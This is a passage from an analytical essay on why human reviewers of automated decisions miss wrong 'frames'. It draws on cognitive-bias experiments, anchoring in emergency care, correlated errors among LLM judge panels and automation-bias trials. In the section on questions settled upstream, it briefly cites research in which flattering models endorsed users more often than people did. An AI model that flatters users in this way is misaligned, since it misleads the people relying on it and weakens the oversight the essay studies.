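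In the terms of the clinic's table, the fault-tree experiments are relevant to premises about what causes a problem, and so indirectly to the option set. Suppose the clinic's staff choose the reason for each absence from a menu of "forgot", "too ill", "no longer needs care" and "other". The experiments suggest that staff would under-record transport problems, and that a small number of "other" entries would be weak evidence that the menu was complete. This applies fairly directly to review forms, many of which have an "other" box. It applies less well to missing courses of action, because participants didn't have to choose a course of action. They also saw the tree only once, while a reviewer who uses the same form for months may learn what it lacks.

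### Premises that sound right

If somebody asks how many animals of each kind Moses took aboard the Ark, most people answer "two", although they know that Noah built it. Thomas Erickson and Mark Mattson described this effect, now called the Moses illusion, in *From Words to Meaning* (1981). Their first experiment used four questions with a similar false detail. On average, participants answered 52 per cent of them as if nothing were wrong, and the researchers checked that they knew the relevant facts. The Conversation reports that 80 per cent of participants missed the error in the original study, but this figure probably refers to the Moses question alone.

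In a second experiment, Erickson and Mattson turned the questions into statements and asked people to judge whether they were true. The rate of missed errors fell to 26.5 per cent, though the wording may not explain the whole drop because they had also switched from a screen to printed booklets. Some drop makes sense, because someone judging a statement has a reason to check every part of it, while someone answering a question looks for the missing information and takes the rest as given. A reviewer asked "How large is this claimant's debt?" would look for the amount and take it as given that the debt exists.

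The usual explanation of the illusion is that people compare a sentence with what they remember and accept a match that is close enough. Moses and Noah are both Old Testament figures with a connection to water, so people accept Moses in a question about Noah. They notice the error if the question names Richard Nixon instead. But the resemblance can be superficial. People also tend to accept a question about the famous line Louis Armstrong said when he first set foot on the moon, even though they know he was a jazz musician.

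A false premise in a frame lasts longest when it is nearly true. Robodebt, for example, relied on averaging income, which gives the right figure for anyone on a steady salary, as most of the officials who handled the scheme presumably were.

Expert knowledge gives some protection. In *Expertise effects in the Moses illusion*, Cantor and Marsh (2017) found that graduate students in biology and history caught more false details in questions about their own field than in questions outside it, but expertise did not remove the illusion. Printing the question in a hard-to-read font also leads more people to catch the false detail, but this seems less useful because they do worse on questions that contain no error. A related claim, that difficult fonts help people solve trick arithmetic problems, did not hold up when Andrew Meyer and colleagues pooled a large set of replications in 2015.

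Reviewers cannot rely on feeling doubt whenever a premise needs checking. Slovic and colleagues described an experiment in which 66 people said which of two causes of death was more common and gave the odds that they were right. When they gave odds of 100 to 1, they were right 73 per cent of the time, not the 99 per cent that those odds imply. Thirty per cent of the participants gave odds of more than 50 to 1 that homicide killed more people than suicide, which was false. In a second experiment, participants first heard a 20-minute lecture on probability and calibration, but they still gave odds of 50 to 1 or more on about a third of the items, and were right on 83 per cent of those. Slovic and colleagues attributed much of this overconfidence to people not realising that their knowledge rests on assumptions, many of them weak.

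The Moses illusion is directly relevant to the premises of a frame, but two differences call for caution in applying it to oversight. People answering a trivia question have little reason to suspect a trap and nothing to lose if they miss it, whereas a reviewer may have the file open and a person's income may depend on the decision. The illusion also concerns facts that people already know. A debt officer who has never met anyone with irregular work may not know the fact that would contradict the premise, and reading more carefully would not help.

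### A first solution that blocks a better one

Skilled people also miss alternatives because a good idea comes to mind first. Psychologists call this the Einstellung effect. In *Why good thoughts block better ones* (2008), Merim Bilalić, Peter McLeod and Fernand Gobet studied it by recording where expert chess players looked on the board.

The players had to find the shortest way to force checkmate. The position allowed a smothered mate, a sequence experienced players know well, in five moves, and a less familiar mate in three. Expert players could find the three-move mate in a nearly identical position where the smothered mate no longer worked. When the smothered mate was available, many of them found it and then missed the shorter one. They said they were looking for something better, but their eyes kept returning to the squares that mattered for the solution they already had.

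This evidence is useful because it separates what people sincerely report from what they do. A reviewer who says she considered the alternatives may be truthful about her intention and still have spent the time going over the first answer. Gaze is an imperfect measure of thought. Someone can look at one square while thinking about another, and some of the looking may have been a reasonable double-check. The comparison position weakens these objections, because the players could find the better move once the familiar one was gone.

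*Inflexibility of experts* (2008), by the same three researchers, measured the size of the effect. When the familiar solution was present, the experts performed roughly as well as players three standard deviations below them in skill. But the effect was weaker in stronger players. Experience therefore supplies the familiar pattern that gets in the way, but enough experience also makes people better at getting past it.

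The chess study is only partly relevant to the option set. A player who announces mate in five when asked for the shortest mate has made an output error. The player can see every legal move on the board, knows that a shorter mate may exist, and can tell from the rules which solution is better. The clinic's receptionist has none of these advantages. Transport is not on her screen, and double-booking works well enough that nobody has told her to look for anything else. The study shows that people can fail to explore even the options open to them. We can't infer from it how often they would find an option that somebody has left out, but it gives little reason to expect them to do better.

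### Searching for one thing and missing another

A task also determines what people attend to. Daniel Simons and Christopher Chabris made this famous in 1999 with a film of people passing a basketball. About half of the viewers who were counting passes didn't see a person in a gorilla suit walk through the game, an effect called inattentional blindness.

In *The Invisible Gorilla Strikes Again* (2013), Trafton Drew, Melissa Võ and Jeremy Wolfe asked 24 radiologists to search chest scans for nodules, small growths that can be an early sign of lung cancer. The last scan contained a picture of a gorilla 48 times the size of the average nodule. Twenty of the radiologists did not report seeing it, although eye-tracking showed that 12 of those 20 had looked straight at it. The researchers gave the same task to 25 people with no medical training, and none of them saw the gorilla.

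A narrow task can lead radiologists to miss signs of disease, not only irrelevant objects such as a gorilla, which they can ignore without harming the patient. In *The invisible breast cancer* (2021), Lauren Williams and colleagues asked 50 radiologists to check scans for lung cancer. The final scan also contained a breast mass 9.1 centimetres across and swollen lymph nodes. With their attention on lung nodules, 66 per cent missed the mass and 30 per cent missed the swollen nodes. When the researchers asked a follow-up group of 30 radiologists to look for a range of abnormalities, only 3 per cent missed the mass and 10 per cent missed the nodes.

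The participants in both groups were trained to read such scans, so the difference between 66 and 3 per cent is strong evidence that the assigned question controls what experts see. It is also encouraging, since a different instruction was enough to make the mass visible to nearly everyone. Experience did not help in the way one might hope. Within the group searching for nodules, neither years in the profession nor success at finding nodules predicted who would miss the mass. (The formal theory of why people ration attention in this way is a matter for the discussion of careful checking.)

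These studies are relevant to a frame's target and to which evidence people consider. The radiologists were looking for nodules and did not notice evidence of a different cancer in front of them. People reviewing an AI system are in a similar position whenever the screen includes information that would show the target is wrong. In the clinic, the receptionist might check attendance dates while a free-text field in the same record contains the words "no bus".

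But a broader instruction can only help reviewers notice what they are shown. It would not have helped the doctors in the care-management programme, who already had a broad question but saw only one file at a time. Williams's radiologists also knew what a breast tumour looks like, whereas a reviewer told to watch for "anything wrong with the question" has no comparable idea of what to look for.

### Descriptions inherited from someone else

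The experiments so far used tasks that researchers designed. Ly, Shekelle and Song (2023), in *Evidence for Anchoring Bias During Physician Decision-Making*, looked for a similar effect in ordinary hospital work. Anchoring is the tendency to rely on one piece of information, often the first, and to adjust too little when more arrives.

The researchers studied records of 108,019 emergency visits between 2011 and 2018 at 104 American hospitals and clinics for military veterans. Every patient had a history of heart failure and had come in short of breath. Heart failure often causes breathlessness, but so does a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs that doctors need to find quickly. Before the doctor saw the patient, a nurse wrote down the reason for the visit. The nurse's note mentioned heart failure in 4.1 per cent of visits, while other notes might say only "shortness of breath".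 The researchers compared the two kinds of visit, in effect among each doctor's own patients, and adjusted for age, medical history, vital signs and other recorded differences.

| | Note mentioned heart failure | Note did not |
|---|---|---|
| Tested for an embolism | 8.8% | 13.4% |
| Average time to that test, if done | 90 minutes | 75 minutes |
| Blood test for heart failure | 78.0% | 71.1% |
| Embolism diagnosed during the visit | 0.08% | 0.23% |
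| Embolism diagnosed within 30 days, including the visit | 1.2% | 1.1% |

Doctors would have been right to test less if a mention of heart failure had meant that an embolism was less likely, but the last row shows that the two groups had about the same rate of embolism after 30 days. Ly and colleagues concluded that the note may have steered doctors away from considering embolism and delayed its diagnosis.

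The evidence for less testing is better than the evidence for delayed diagnosis. The 4.1 per cent amounts to about 4,400 visits. Before adjustment, doctors diagnosed an embolism in 0.05 per cent of them, or about two patients. At the rate in the other visits, they would have diagnosed ten or eleven. A few cases recorded differently would change that comparison a lot. The 30-day figures are uncertain too, and the true rate could be about a fifth lower when the note mentioned heart failure. Even then, the drop in risk would be smaller than the drop in testing, which was about a third.

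Mentions of heart failure in the notes were probably not random, according to JournalFeed, which summarises medical research for practising doctors. Of the patients whose notes mentioned it, 43.6 per cent had earlier hospital admissions for worsening heart failure, against 25.5 per cent of the others. The researchers adjusted for such admissions, but they could not see everything a doctor sees, such as swelling in both legs. JournalFeed adds that the tests counted as a search for an embolism have other uses. Ly and colleagues also raise the possibility that the patient's description influenced the doctor directly and the note only recorded it, since a patient who tells the nurse "it's my heart again" will probably tell the doctor the same thing. This hardly matters here, because the doctor would have inherited the description either way.

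Of these studies, this one comes closest to a frame error in real work. Every patient did have heart failure, so a supervisor who checked the note for accuracy would have found nothing to correct. But the note could change the question the doctor was trying to answer, from "why is this patient short of breath?" to something like "how bad is the heart failure?" A doctor can order the right blood test for the second question, read it correctly and answer that question well, but still miss a clot.

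Unlike many reviewers of automated decisions, the doctors were free to ask the wider question, and they could order any test they liked. The note also came from a colleague, and people may treat a description from an AI system differently. Experiments with AI advice address that more directly. The effect amounts to about five fewer patients tested in every hundred, and Ly and colleagues think that anchoring probably contributes little to delayed diagnosis compared with other causes.

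Ly and colleagues suggest giving doctors the patient's symptoms instead of a diagnosis. JournalFeed objects that nurses are right to provide the information and that the problem is how doctors respond to it. The objection has some force, because heart failure is why many of these patients cannot breathe, and a doctor who learns of it late may be slower to treat it.

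## Why does careful checking inside a frame not show that the frame is wrong?

Even if a reviewer had none of these weaknesses and caught every wrong answer a system gave, the decisions could still serve their purpose badly, and the reviewer's results might not show it. Part of the reason is probability. It also matters which information people choose to look at, and how much a second opinion adds when both reviewers see the problem the same way.

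### The limit on what checking can achieve

A scientific report might put the chance of some catastrophe at one in a billion. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, pointed out that this is the chance of catastrophe only if the report's own argument is sound. The full probability has two parts:

P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A)

Here X is the catastrophe, and A means that the argument is sound. Suppose there is a one in a thousand chance that the argument has a serious flaw, and a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe if it does. The second part, the risk from a flawed argument, is then one in a million, so the true risk is about a thousand times the reported risk.

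An argument can fail because of an inadequate theory, an inadequate model or a miscalculation. Rechecking the calculations deals only with miscalculation. At the Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954, the designers expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15. They understood the theory, but their model left out the decay of lithium-7, which supplied most of the energy, so a perfect check of their calculations would have confirmed the wrong yield.

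Ord and colleagues call a model adequate if it predicts the relevant features as precisely as the purpose requires. A climate model can be adequate for someone who needs global temperatures and inadequate for someone who needs local rainfall. This is close to the idea of a frame that fits its purpose, and the same formula works for decisions:

P(good) = P(good | frame fits) P(frame fits) + P(good | frame does not fit) P(frame does not fit)

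In the clinic that double-books the slots of patients likely to miss their appointments, a decision is good if it helps patients get seen. Suppose the frame fits 90 per cent of patients, and 98 per cent of the decisions about them are good. The other 10 per cent have problems the frame leaves out, such as having no transport. Only 40 per cent of the decisions about them are good, and those perhaps turn out well because a neighbour offers a lift. The table shows what two kinds of review would achieve for 1,000 patients.

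| | Good decisions where the frame fits (900 patients) | Good decisions where it does not (100 patients) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 882 | 40 | 92.2% |
| Perfect correction of output errors | 900 | 40 | 94.0% |
| Half of the misfits caught, no outputs corrected | 882 | 65 | 94.7% |

In the last row, staff identify 50 of the 100 patients whom the frame does not fit and make good decisions for 45 of them (nine in ten). They also make good decisions for 20 of the 50 they miss.

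More careful checking cannot raise the 94.0 per cent ceiling, which depends only on how many patients the frame fits and how the others fare. The advantage of the frame review is much more fragile. If 97 per cent of decisions inside the frame were good instead of 98, perfect output correction would add 2.7 percentage points, more than the 2.5 that the frame review adds. Perfect output correction would also add more if staff caught only a third of the misfits, or if the frame failed to fit only 7 per cent of patients.

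False alarms would lower the frame review's total. If staff also pulled 90 well-served patients out of the normal process by mistake and handled nine in ten of them well, the total would drop to just under 94.0 per cent. The table overstates the benefit of output correction, because nobody corrects outputs perfectly. But it also assumes that checking outputs never helps the misfits, although a receptionist might learn about the bus while checking a date.

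The frame seems to deserve more worry as the answers inside it improve, because it then causes a larger share of the remaining harm. Ord and colleagues note that a small chance of a flawed argument hardly matters if a report already puts the risk at 10 per cent, since allowing for it might only change the figure to 10.001 per cent. Likewise, if only 70 per cent of the clinic's decisions were good where the frame fits, output errors would cause 270 of the 330 bad decisions, and the clinic should fix those first. If 98 per cent were good, the frame would cause 60 of the 78 bad decisions.

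A clean result from checking is also poor evidence that the frame fits. Evidence favours one possibility over another only if it is more likely under the first. If outputs pass the check equally often whether or not the frame fits a patient, a pass leaves the 90 per cent unchanged. A pass can even make it less likely that the frame fits. On the clinic's typical day, the system flagged 20 patients, 16 stayed away, and nine of those needed a lift. If the four who came had transport, a flagged patient has a 45 per cent chance of needing a lift. Once she stays away as predicted, the chance rises to 56 per cent.

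### What people think they need to know

The clinic could discover the problem by reading the notes it already has on why patients stay away. *Channeled Attention and Stable Errors* (Gagnon-Bartsch, Rabin and Schwartzstein, 2023) presents a mathematical model of how people can overlook such evidence indefinitely.

The person in their model reasons well from a false starting point. She updates her beliefs by the rules of probability, but she begins by giving the truth no chance at all. After each decision, she can see how every available choice would have turned out, and she can freely look up past results. Attention costs her almost nothing. But she attends only to information that, according to her own beliefs, could help her choose better. Whether she discovers her error depends on this ratio:

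P(what she notices | her beliefs) / P(what she notices | the truth)

If the ratio can fall towards zero as evidence accumulates, the error is unstable, and she may notice that something is wrong. If she can follow her strategy without the ratio ever falling this way, the error is stable.

One of their examples is a patient who takes a useless cold medicine. Suppose, using invented figures, that half of all colds clear up quickly with or without the medicine. The patient is certain that only one in eight clears up quickly without it, and she wants to learn how well it works. A quick recovery is worth $40 to her, and the medicine costs $10. She keeps track of the colds she treats and correctly learns that half of them clear up quickly. She concludes that the medicine raises her chances by 37.5 percentage points, which is worth $15, so she keeps buying it.

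Everything she notices fits her beliefs. The contrary evidence is in untreated colds, her own or a friend's, but she doesn't count those because she thinks she already knows the answer. If she counted twenty, she might find that ten cleared up quickly, a result almost 4,000 times less likely under her belief than under the truth. Twenty out of forty would be about 15 million times less likely.

The clinic's staff would be in the same position if they were sure that patients miss appointments because the patients are unreliable. They would count absences, find about as many as predicted, and see no reason to read the switchboard's notes.

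Higher stakes do not necessarily help. Once the patient has dismissed the data as useless, its true value does not affect her decision to ignore it, so the error can persist even when it does her great harm. Giving her a complete archive of past results does not help either, since she could already look them up.

Delegation makes it easier for an error to last. Gagnon-Bartsch and colleagues describe a ride-hailing firm whose pricing algorithm assumes that demand falls smoothly as prices rise, but demand actually drops sharply between $14.99 and $15.00. If the firm only has to decide each day whether to keep using the algorithm, it never needs to examine demand. They prove that, in their model, any error can survive this kind of delegation, though not that it always will.

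People discover their errors when they come across contrary evidence while trying to answer their own questions. Suppose the patient is unsure whether one in eight or one in four untreated colds clears up quickly, and she has a reason to measure the rate exactly. Her count will settle near one half, which neither possibility explains. Someone who is wrong is therefore often better off being unsure. Gagnon-Bartsch and colleagues cite a 2022 experiment by Esponda and colleagues in which participants repeatedly made predictions and saw the results. The researchers told some participants some of the underlying figures, and these participants were less likely to use the results to correct a common error in judging probabilities. The others paid more attention to the results because they had to learn the figures from them.

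Being unsure is not always enough to reveal a wrong frame, because a yes-or-no decision may require only a rough look at the evidence. A gym member can decide whether to renew without working out exactly how often she goes. A financial analyst who only recommends buying or selling a share can keep believing a false theory of how the company's earnings move. An analyst who must also forecast those earnings has to follow their history more closely. Gagnon-Bartsch and colleagues prove that any error that can survive in the forecaster's job can also survive in the recommender's, but not the other way round. A reviewer who only approves or rejects outputs has a job much more like the recommender's.

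Newcomers can have an advantage for the same reason. Imagine a shop owner who misjudges how customers respond to prices. The owner already knows that demand is low, so has no reason to study the sales figures. A consultant shares the misjudgement but doesn't know whether demand is high or low, so she has to study the figures, and she may find that they fit neither possibility.

The model is a theory about when errors can last, and it simplifies people in two opposite ways. Its agent assigns the truth zero probability, yet attends fully to anything she considers useful. If she had any initial doubt, she would eventually notice her mistake, whereas a real person with a slight doubt may never check. Because the model deals with false beliefs, it applies best to a frame's premises and evidence, and less well when people have correct beliefs but pursue the wrong purpose.

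### When surprising results expose a frame

A bad frame may never lead people to reconsider it, because a result surprises people only if they notice it and expected something else. Gagnon-Bartsch and colleagues discuss a bagel seller, a trained economist, who baked sensible quantities but persistently set the wrong prices. If he had misjudged how many bagels people would buy at the price he charged, his profits would have differed from his expectations. But he got no such warning about prices he did not charge. The economist Steven Levitt found the mistake using the seller's own data. The hospital software that ranked patients by cost was similar, since its cost predictions kept coming true.

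Many mismatches also appear only in totals. Gagnon-Bartsch and colleagues call these "statistical gorillas", after the film in which viewers counting passes miss the gorilla. Nobody at the clinic is surprised when one patient misses a bus. It is much more striking that the same problem keeps nine people away every day, but someone has to count the reasons for absences to see this.

People do discover that a frame is wrong when it leads to a false prediction about something they already track. A man who uses a worthless baldness cure will eventually notice that his hair hasn't grown back. He would get no such warning from a worthless cold cure, because colds always end. The Castle Bravo designers learned of their error at once because they had predicted the yield. Ord and colleagues suggest using such predictions as a test. If a theory about rare disasters also implies how often smaller ones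 should happen, people can compare that figure with the record.

Some events attract attention no matter what people are looking for, and the theory of channeled attention mostly leaves these out. Gagnon-Bartsch and colleagues reply that a single observation typically isn't enough to show people that their own theory is wrong. That seems right for the clinic, but less so for a failure as dramatic as Castle Bravo.

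Even when people notice a surprising result, they may blame an output error. In the clinic's figures, 77 per cent of the bad decisions concern patients whom the frame does not fit, so a reviewer who treated every bad decision as an output error would usually be wrong. In Robodebt, the department could treat each disproved debt as an isolated mistake. To learn about the frame from such cases, somebody has to compare them and look for a common cause.

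### What extra reviewers add

Organisations often respond to missed errors by adding reviewers. Suppose three reviewers each miss a certain frame error 95 per cent of the time. If their misses are independent, the chance that all three miss it is 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95, or about 86 per cent. If they share one frame, so that when one misses the error they all do, the chance is still 95 per cent, and the two extra reviewers make no difference.

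Suppose each reviewer misses a frame error 95 per cent of the time. Even if the reviewers are independent, it takes 14 of them to make it more likely than not that somebody notices. Output errors are often easier to see. Three independent reviewers who each miss 30 per cent of them would all miss a given error less than 3 per cent of the time. For the frame error, it would be more useful to replace one of the three reviewers with somebody who notices it half the time. The chance that everyone misses it would then fall to 45 per cent, if the misses are independent.

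The same condition applies to arguments. Ord and colleagues explain that a second argument reduces the danger of a hidden flaw if it is independent of the first. They praise a safety analysis of the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, for combining several arguments about microscopic black holes, with each later argument covering a case in which the previous one fails. The analysis argued that such black holes would decay. If they didn't, they would probably keep an electric charge, which would make those produced by cosmic rays easier to stop. If that was wrong too, any that could consume the Earth quickly would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

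Experts overlooked the same premise in the safety case for an earlier American accelerator. The case relied partly on the fact that cosmic rays had struck the Earth, the Moon and the stars for ages without destroying them. In 2005, when the accelerator had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that people could make this observation only on a planet that had survived, so the Earth's survival was weaker evidence than it seemed. Their corrected estimate of the risk was still below one in a trillion a year, so the flaw did not overturn the conclusion.

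Recent studies of language models measure how much shared errors reduce the value of a panel. Researchers use groups of such models as judges, for instance to grade the outputs of other systems. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), all nine judges were wrong on 51 items out of 1,000, when independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. A standard formula converts this kind of overlap into an equivalent number of independent judges:

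effective judges = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of judges, and ρ is the average correlation between the errors of two judges. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.39, the result is about 2.2. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reported 3.5 for a panel of ten. It also found that changing the model family, the style of instructions or the random starting point for training did not eliminate the shared errors.

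Diversity still helps somewhat. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of automatic labelling for online shops, reports a correlation of 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different ones. Its 21 judges were worth about 2.6 independent votes, yet the panel did better than any single member. Reviewers with overlapping errors can therefore be worth having, even if they add much less than the same number of independent reviewers would. These studies counted wrong answers to a set question, and human panels may differ. The overlap could be greater still with a frame error, because everyone on the panel has received the same wrong question.

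### Counting the same evidence twice

Shared errors are more dangerous when people take agreement as independent confirmation. Correlation neglect is the tendency to treat sources as independent when they draw on the same evidence. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) works out how this tendency could affect a person advised by an AI system.

In their model, the person and the AI system both estimate an unknown quantity from a common pool of clues. The overlap, λ, is the share of the system's clues that the person already has. She combines the two estimates as if they had no clues in common, so she counts the shared ones twice. Her average squared error is then:

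1/T + 2λτ_A/T², where T = τ_0 + τ_H + τ_A

The precisions τ_0, τ_H and τ_A measure how much information comes from background knowledge, the person's own clues and the system's clues. The first term of the formula is the error she believes she has, and the second is the penalty for overlap. The table sets the three precisions to 1, 1 and 0.5.

| Average squared error | 20% overlap | 80% overlap |
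|---|---|---|
| Without the system's advice | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| With advice, as she believes | 0.400 | 0.400 |
| With advice, in fact | 0.432 | 0.528 |
| With advice, if she allowed for the overlap | 0.430 | 0.493 |

At 80 per cent overlap, the advice makes her more confident and less accurate, although it contains some new information. In this model, advice always helps if the overlap is below one half. Above one half, it helps only if the system's precision exceeds (τ_0 + τ_H)(2λ − 1), which is 1.2 in this example. Amin and colleagues present no new data and rely on earlier experiments for the claim that people neglect correlation, so how often real reviewers are in the harmful range is still unknown.

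People can sometimes discover the overlap, and less feedback may help. Gagnon-Bartsch and colleagues imagine a new employee with two colleagues, the second of whom copies the first's advice. Suppose she knows how reliable the first colleague is but is unsure about the second. If she always learns later whether the advice was right, she can judge the second by his results and never compare the two. Without that feedback, she can judge him only by how often he agrees with the first, and she discovers that he is copying because they always agree.

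Correlation neglect can explain why a reviewer is too confident in a shared answer, but a frame error can occur even when the reviewer and the system use separate evidence. Amin and colleagues assume that both parties are estimating the right quantity. In the clinic, a receptionist might know from a phone call that a patient will miss tomorrow's appointment, while the system predicts the same from past attendance. Both are right, and because they used different evidence, their agreement is good evidence that the patient will be absent. But the clinic still doesn't know whether a taxi would bring her in.

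## What does an AI system add to the difficulty?

If a colleague tells the receptionist that a patient will miss tomorrow's appointment, she can ask him why the clinic wants to know. She can't ask that of a score on a screen, and the people who could answer may work for a software company she has never dealt with. But Kimball's engineer went wrong without any software, and the emergency doctors inherited a misleading description from a nurse. Blaming AI for part of the difficulty therefore requires evidence that it causes problems that a colleague or a paper form doesn't, or causes more of them.

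Researchers have run many experiments on people who receive advice from AI, nearly all of them about output errors. They either planted wrong answers or let the system make its own mistakes, then looked at how people responded. None of the experiments below gave people a correct answer to a question that failed to serve its purpose. They show how strongly a system's output can influence a reviewer, but we can only infer how the results apply to frames, and some of these inferences are much safer than others.

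### A question settled upstream

The designers of the care-management software chose cost as its target long before doctors used it. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) observe in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that oversight of such systems focused on a single output, such as a prediction or a risk score, and aimed mainly to ensure that it was correct. Such oversight leaves the choice of target to whoever built the system. Most experiments on oversight also fix the question in advance, because researchers couldn't otherwise mark people's answers.

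A paper form and an AI system both fix the question in advance, but the form has the question printed on it. A score from 1 to 20, like the one at the Allegheny hotline, doesn't show what it predicts.

Reviewers may not know who made the choices. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers about software agents, AI systems that plan and carry out programming tasks largely by themselves. One developer had to ask another team to set up the agents, and thought that team had probably also chosen the model. Another was unsure what kind of reasoning the agents used. The researchers planted no errors of either kind, and 12 of the 17 worked at the researchers' own company, so the interviews can't show how common this is. But the developers understand software, and a benefits officer would probably know less.

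People find it hard to say what they want, so a user who writes her own question to a language model can still frame it wrongly. One developer gave the example of asking an agent for a journey from X to Y with a break at T. The agent writes code that stops at T, but the program needed a setting for how long to stop. A reviewer who compares the code with the request will find that they match, and the reviewer is often the person who wrote the request. The model may not point out the problem either. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which flattering models endorsed users more often than people did when judging the same situations.

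The evidence for this first mechanism therefore comes from cases and interviews rather than experiments. This mechanism also bears most directly on frames, since it requires no extrapolation from wrong answers.

### When the answer comes first

*Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises the usual distinction between two kinds of mistake that automation bias can cause. People make errors of commission when they follow incorrect advice, and errors of omission when they miss problems that the aid did not flag. A missed frame error looks more like an omission, since a system built around the wrong target gives no signal that the target is wrong. However, the best recent trial tested errors of commission.

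In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues studied 44 physicians in Pakistan between June and August 2025. The physicians had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could use conventional resources and were free to consult or ignore recommendations from ChatGPT-4o.

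The researchers randomly assigned 22 physicians to receive the recommendations unaltered and another 22 to receive them with deliberate errors in three of the six. Three physicians who did not know which group each answer came from then graded the answers on the range of diagnoses considered, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

| | Unaltered advice | Flawed advice | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
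|---|---|---|---|
| Overall diagnostic score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points (8.3 to 19.7) |
| First-choice diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6) |

These figures are averages over all six cases, but only three contained errors. If the flawed advice did no harm in the other three, the average loss on the flawed cases was twice as large, or about 28 points on the overall score and 37 on the first-choice diagnosis. The trial was small, though, and its registered protocol, *Trust or Verify?*, lists 50 participants, while the results cover 44.

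The researchers planted errors in the AI's output. The question "What is wrong with this patient?" was the right one throughout, and a physician who worked through the case alone could have found the right answer. The trial therefore doesn't show how often physicians would miss a wrong question, but it does show that after 20 hours of training they could still be influenced by advice they were free to ignore. There was no untrained group, so the course may have helped somewhat. It would be optimistic to expect such a course to prepare people for the harder job of doubting the question itself.

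If one of these physicians had written the flawed diagnosis in a real patient's file, it would also have framed the case for the next doctor, much as "heart failure" did for the emergency doctors. An output error at one stage then becomes a false premise at the next, and a reviewer who checks only the second stage's output will miss the error.

### Is this about AI at all?

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu argued in reply to the trial that any inaccurate information would have the same effect. On their view, doctors who receive wrong information will make worse diagnoses, whether it comes from a language model, a textbook or a consultant.

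The trial can't show that the source of the advice mattered, because both groups received advice from ChatGPT-4o and nobody received the same errors from a human. It also had no group without advice, so although physicians given flawed advice did worse than those given good advice, they may have done no worse than they would have alone.

Other evidence supports the reply. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) re-examines a 2022 experiment by Vodrahalli and colleagues, in which people stated a belief, received advice labelled as coming from a human or an AI system, and stated their belief again. The two labels produced similar changes in belief. The nurse's note about heart failure also supports the reply, because it came from a human colleague.

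Zwaan and her co-authors may therefore be right about the label "automation bias" while the practical problem remains. A colleague offers an opinion now and then, but software can attach one to every case. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) points out that search engines, writing assistants and workplace software increasingly show suggestions before users have formed a view. In one of its experiments, with no money at stake, people declined to judge 35% of the time without AI advice and 1% of the time with it. Paying for accuracy raised the second figure only to 7%. The advice in these experiments could be wrong, but the questions were fixed, so the errors were output errors. The result still matters for frames because a reviewer who doubts the question usually has to hold off answering it, and AI advice made people far less willing to do that. However,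 people who say "I don't know" may be doubting only their own knowledge, not the question.

How often people follow bad advice varies a good deal. In a trial of AI for lung pathology, *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), the displayed prediction was wrong in 120 of 5,264 readings, and adopting a wrong prediction harmed the pathologist's reading in only 12. If those 12 all fall among the 120, about one in ten wrong predictions had this effect. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), another pathology study, put automation bias at roughly 7 per cent in its purest form. Time pressure didn't make it more frequent but seemed to make it more severe. Both studies measured output errors. In Qazi's study, the group given flawed advice faced errors in half its cases, which helps explain why its average fell so far.

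The low figures are good news for ordinary checking, but they are little evidence of how well people catch framing errors. A pathologist can reject a wrong prediction because the slide contradicts it, but nothing on the slide would show that the system was set to predict the wrong thing.

The effort needed to correct an AI system also matters. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra work. These too were output errors, but the finding probably applies to framing errors as well, since questioning a frame nearly always takes more work than changing an answer. The receptionist can remove a flag with one click, but to suggest taxis she has to find a manager and make a case.

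### Does the order matter?

If early advice shapes a reviewer's thinking, showing it later should help. *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 153 primary care physicians, who diagnosed skin conditions from photographs. One group committed to an answer before seeing the system's suggestion. The other saw the suggestion at once, answered, and then reconsidered with the suggestion hidden. Each physician saw 12 cases, and the system was wrong in two or three of them. The system made these errors itself, but the researchers picked cases to keep the number of errors steady.

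By the end, the two groups were about equally accurate. Xu and colleagues called participants deferential if they were right only when the system was right. Among physicians who received explanations written by a language model, however, seeing the AI's suggestion first raised the share of deferential participants by 19 percentage points. In a parallel experiment with 623 members of the public, the average rise was 8.4 points and was not statistically significant.

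The 19-point difference is somewhat uncertain because it rests on few physicians. They were spread over eight versions of the experiment, so each version had about 19 people if the groups were equal, and the difference amounts to about four of them. The "deferential" label is also imprecise. Physicians without AI help named the right condition first only 11.5 per cent of the time. Someone with that hit rate who ignored the system would get both of two cases wrong 78 per cent of the time, and could be placed in the deferential group by accident. This applies to either order, so it doesn't explain the difference, but it adds noise to a small sample. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from the lead author's department, presents the effect on physicians with more confidence than these numbers justify.

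Two further studies varied when people saw the AI's output, with somewhat different results. In *First Impressions* (2026), people rated products after reading customer reviews and an AI summary. The summary influenced their ratings more when it came before the reviews, while the reviews had the same influence in either position. This suggests that AI text gains influence from coming first in a way that other information does not, although a summary written by a person might have the same effect. The study was not about errors and included no planted ones. *AI Consilium* (2026) reports a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues in which doctors did better with AI than with conventional resources whether the AI gave the first or second opinion, so good advice can evidently help in either position.

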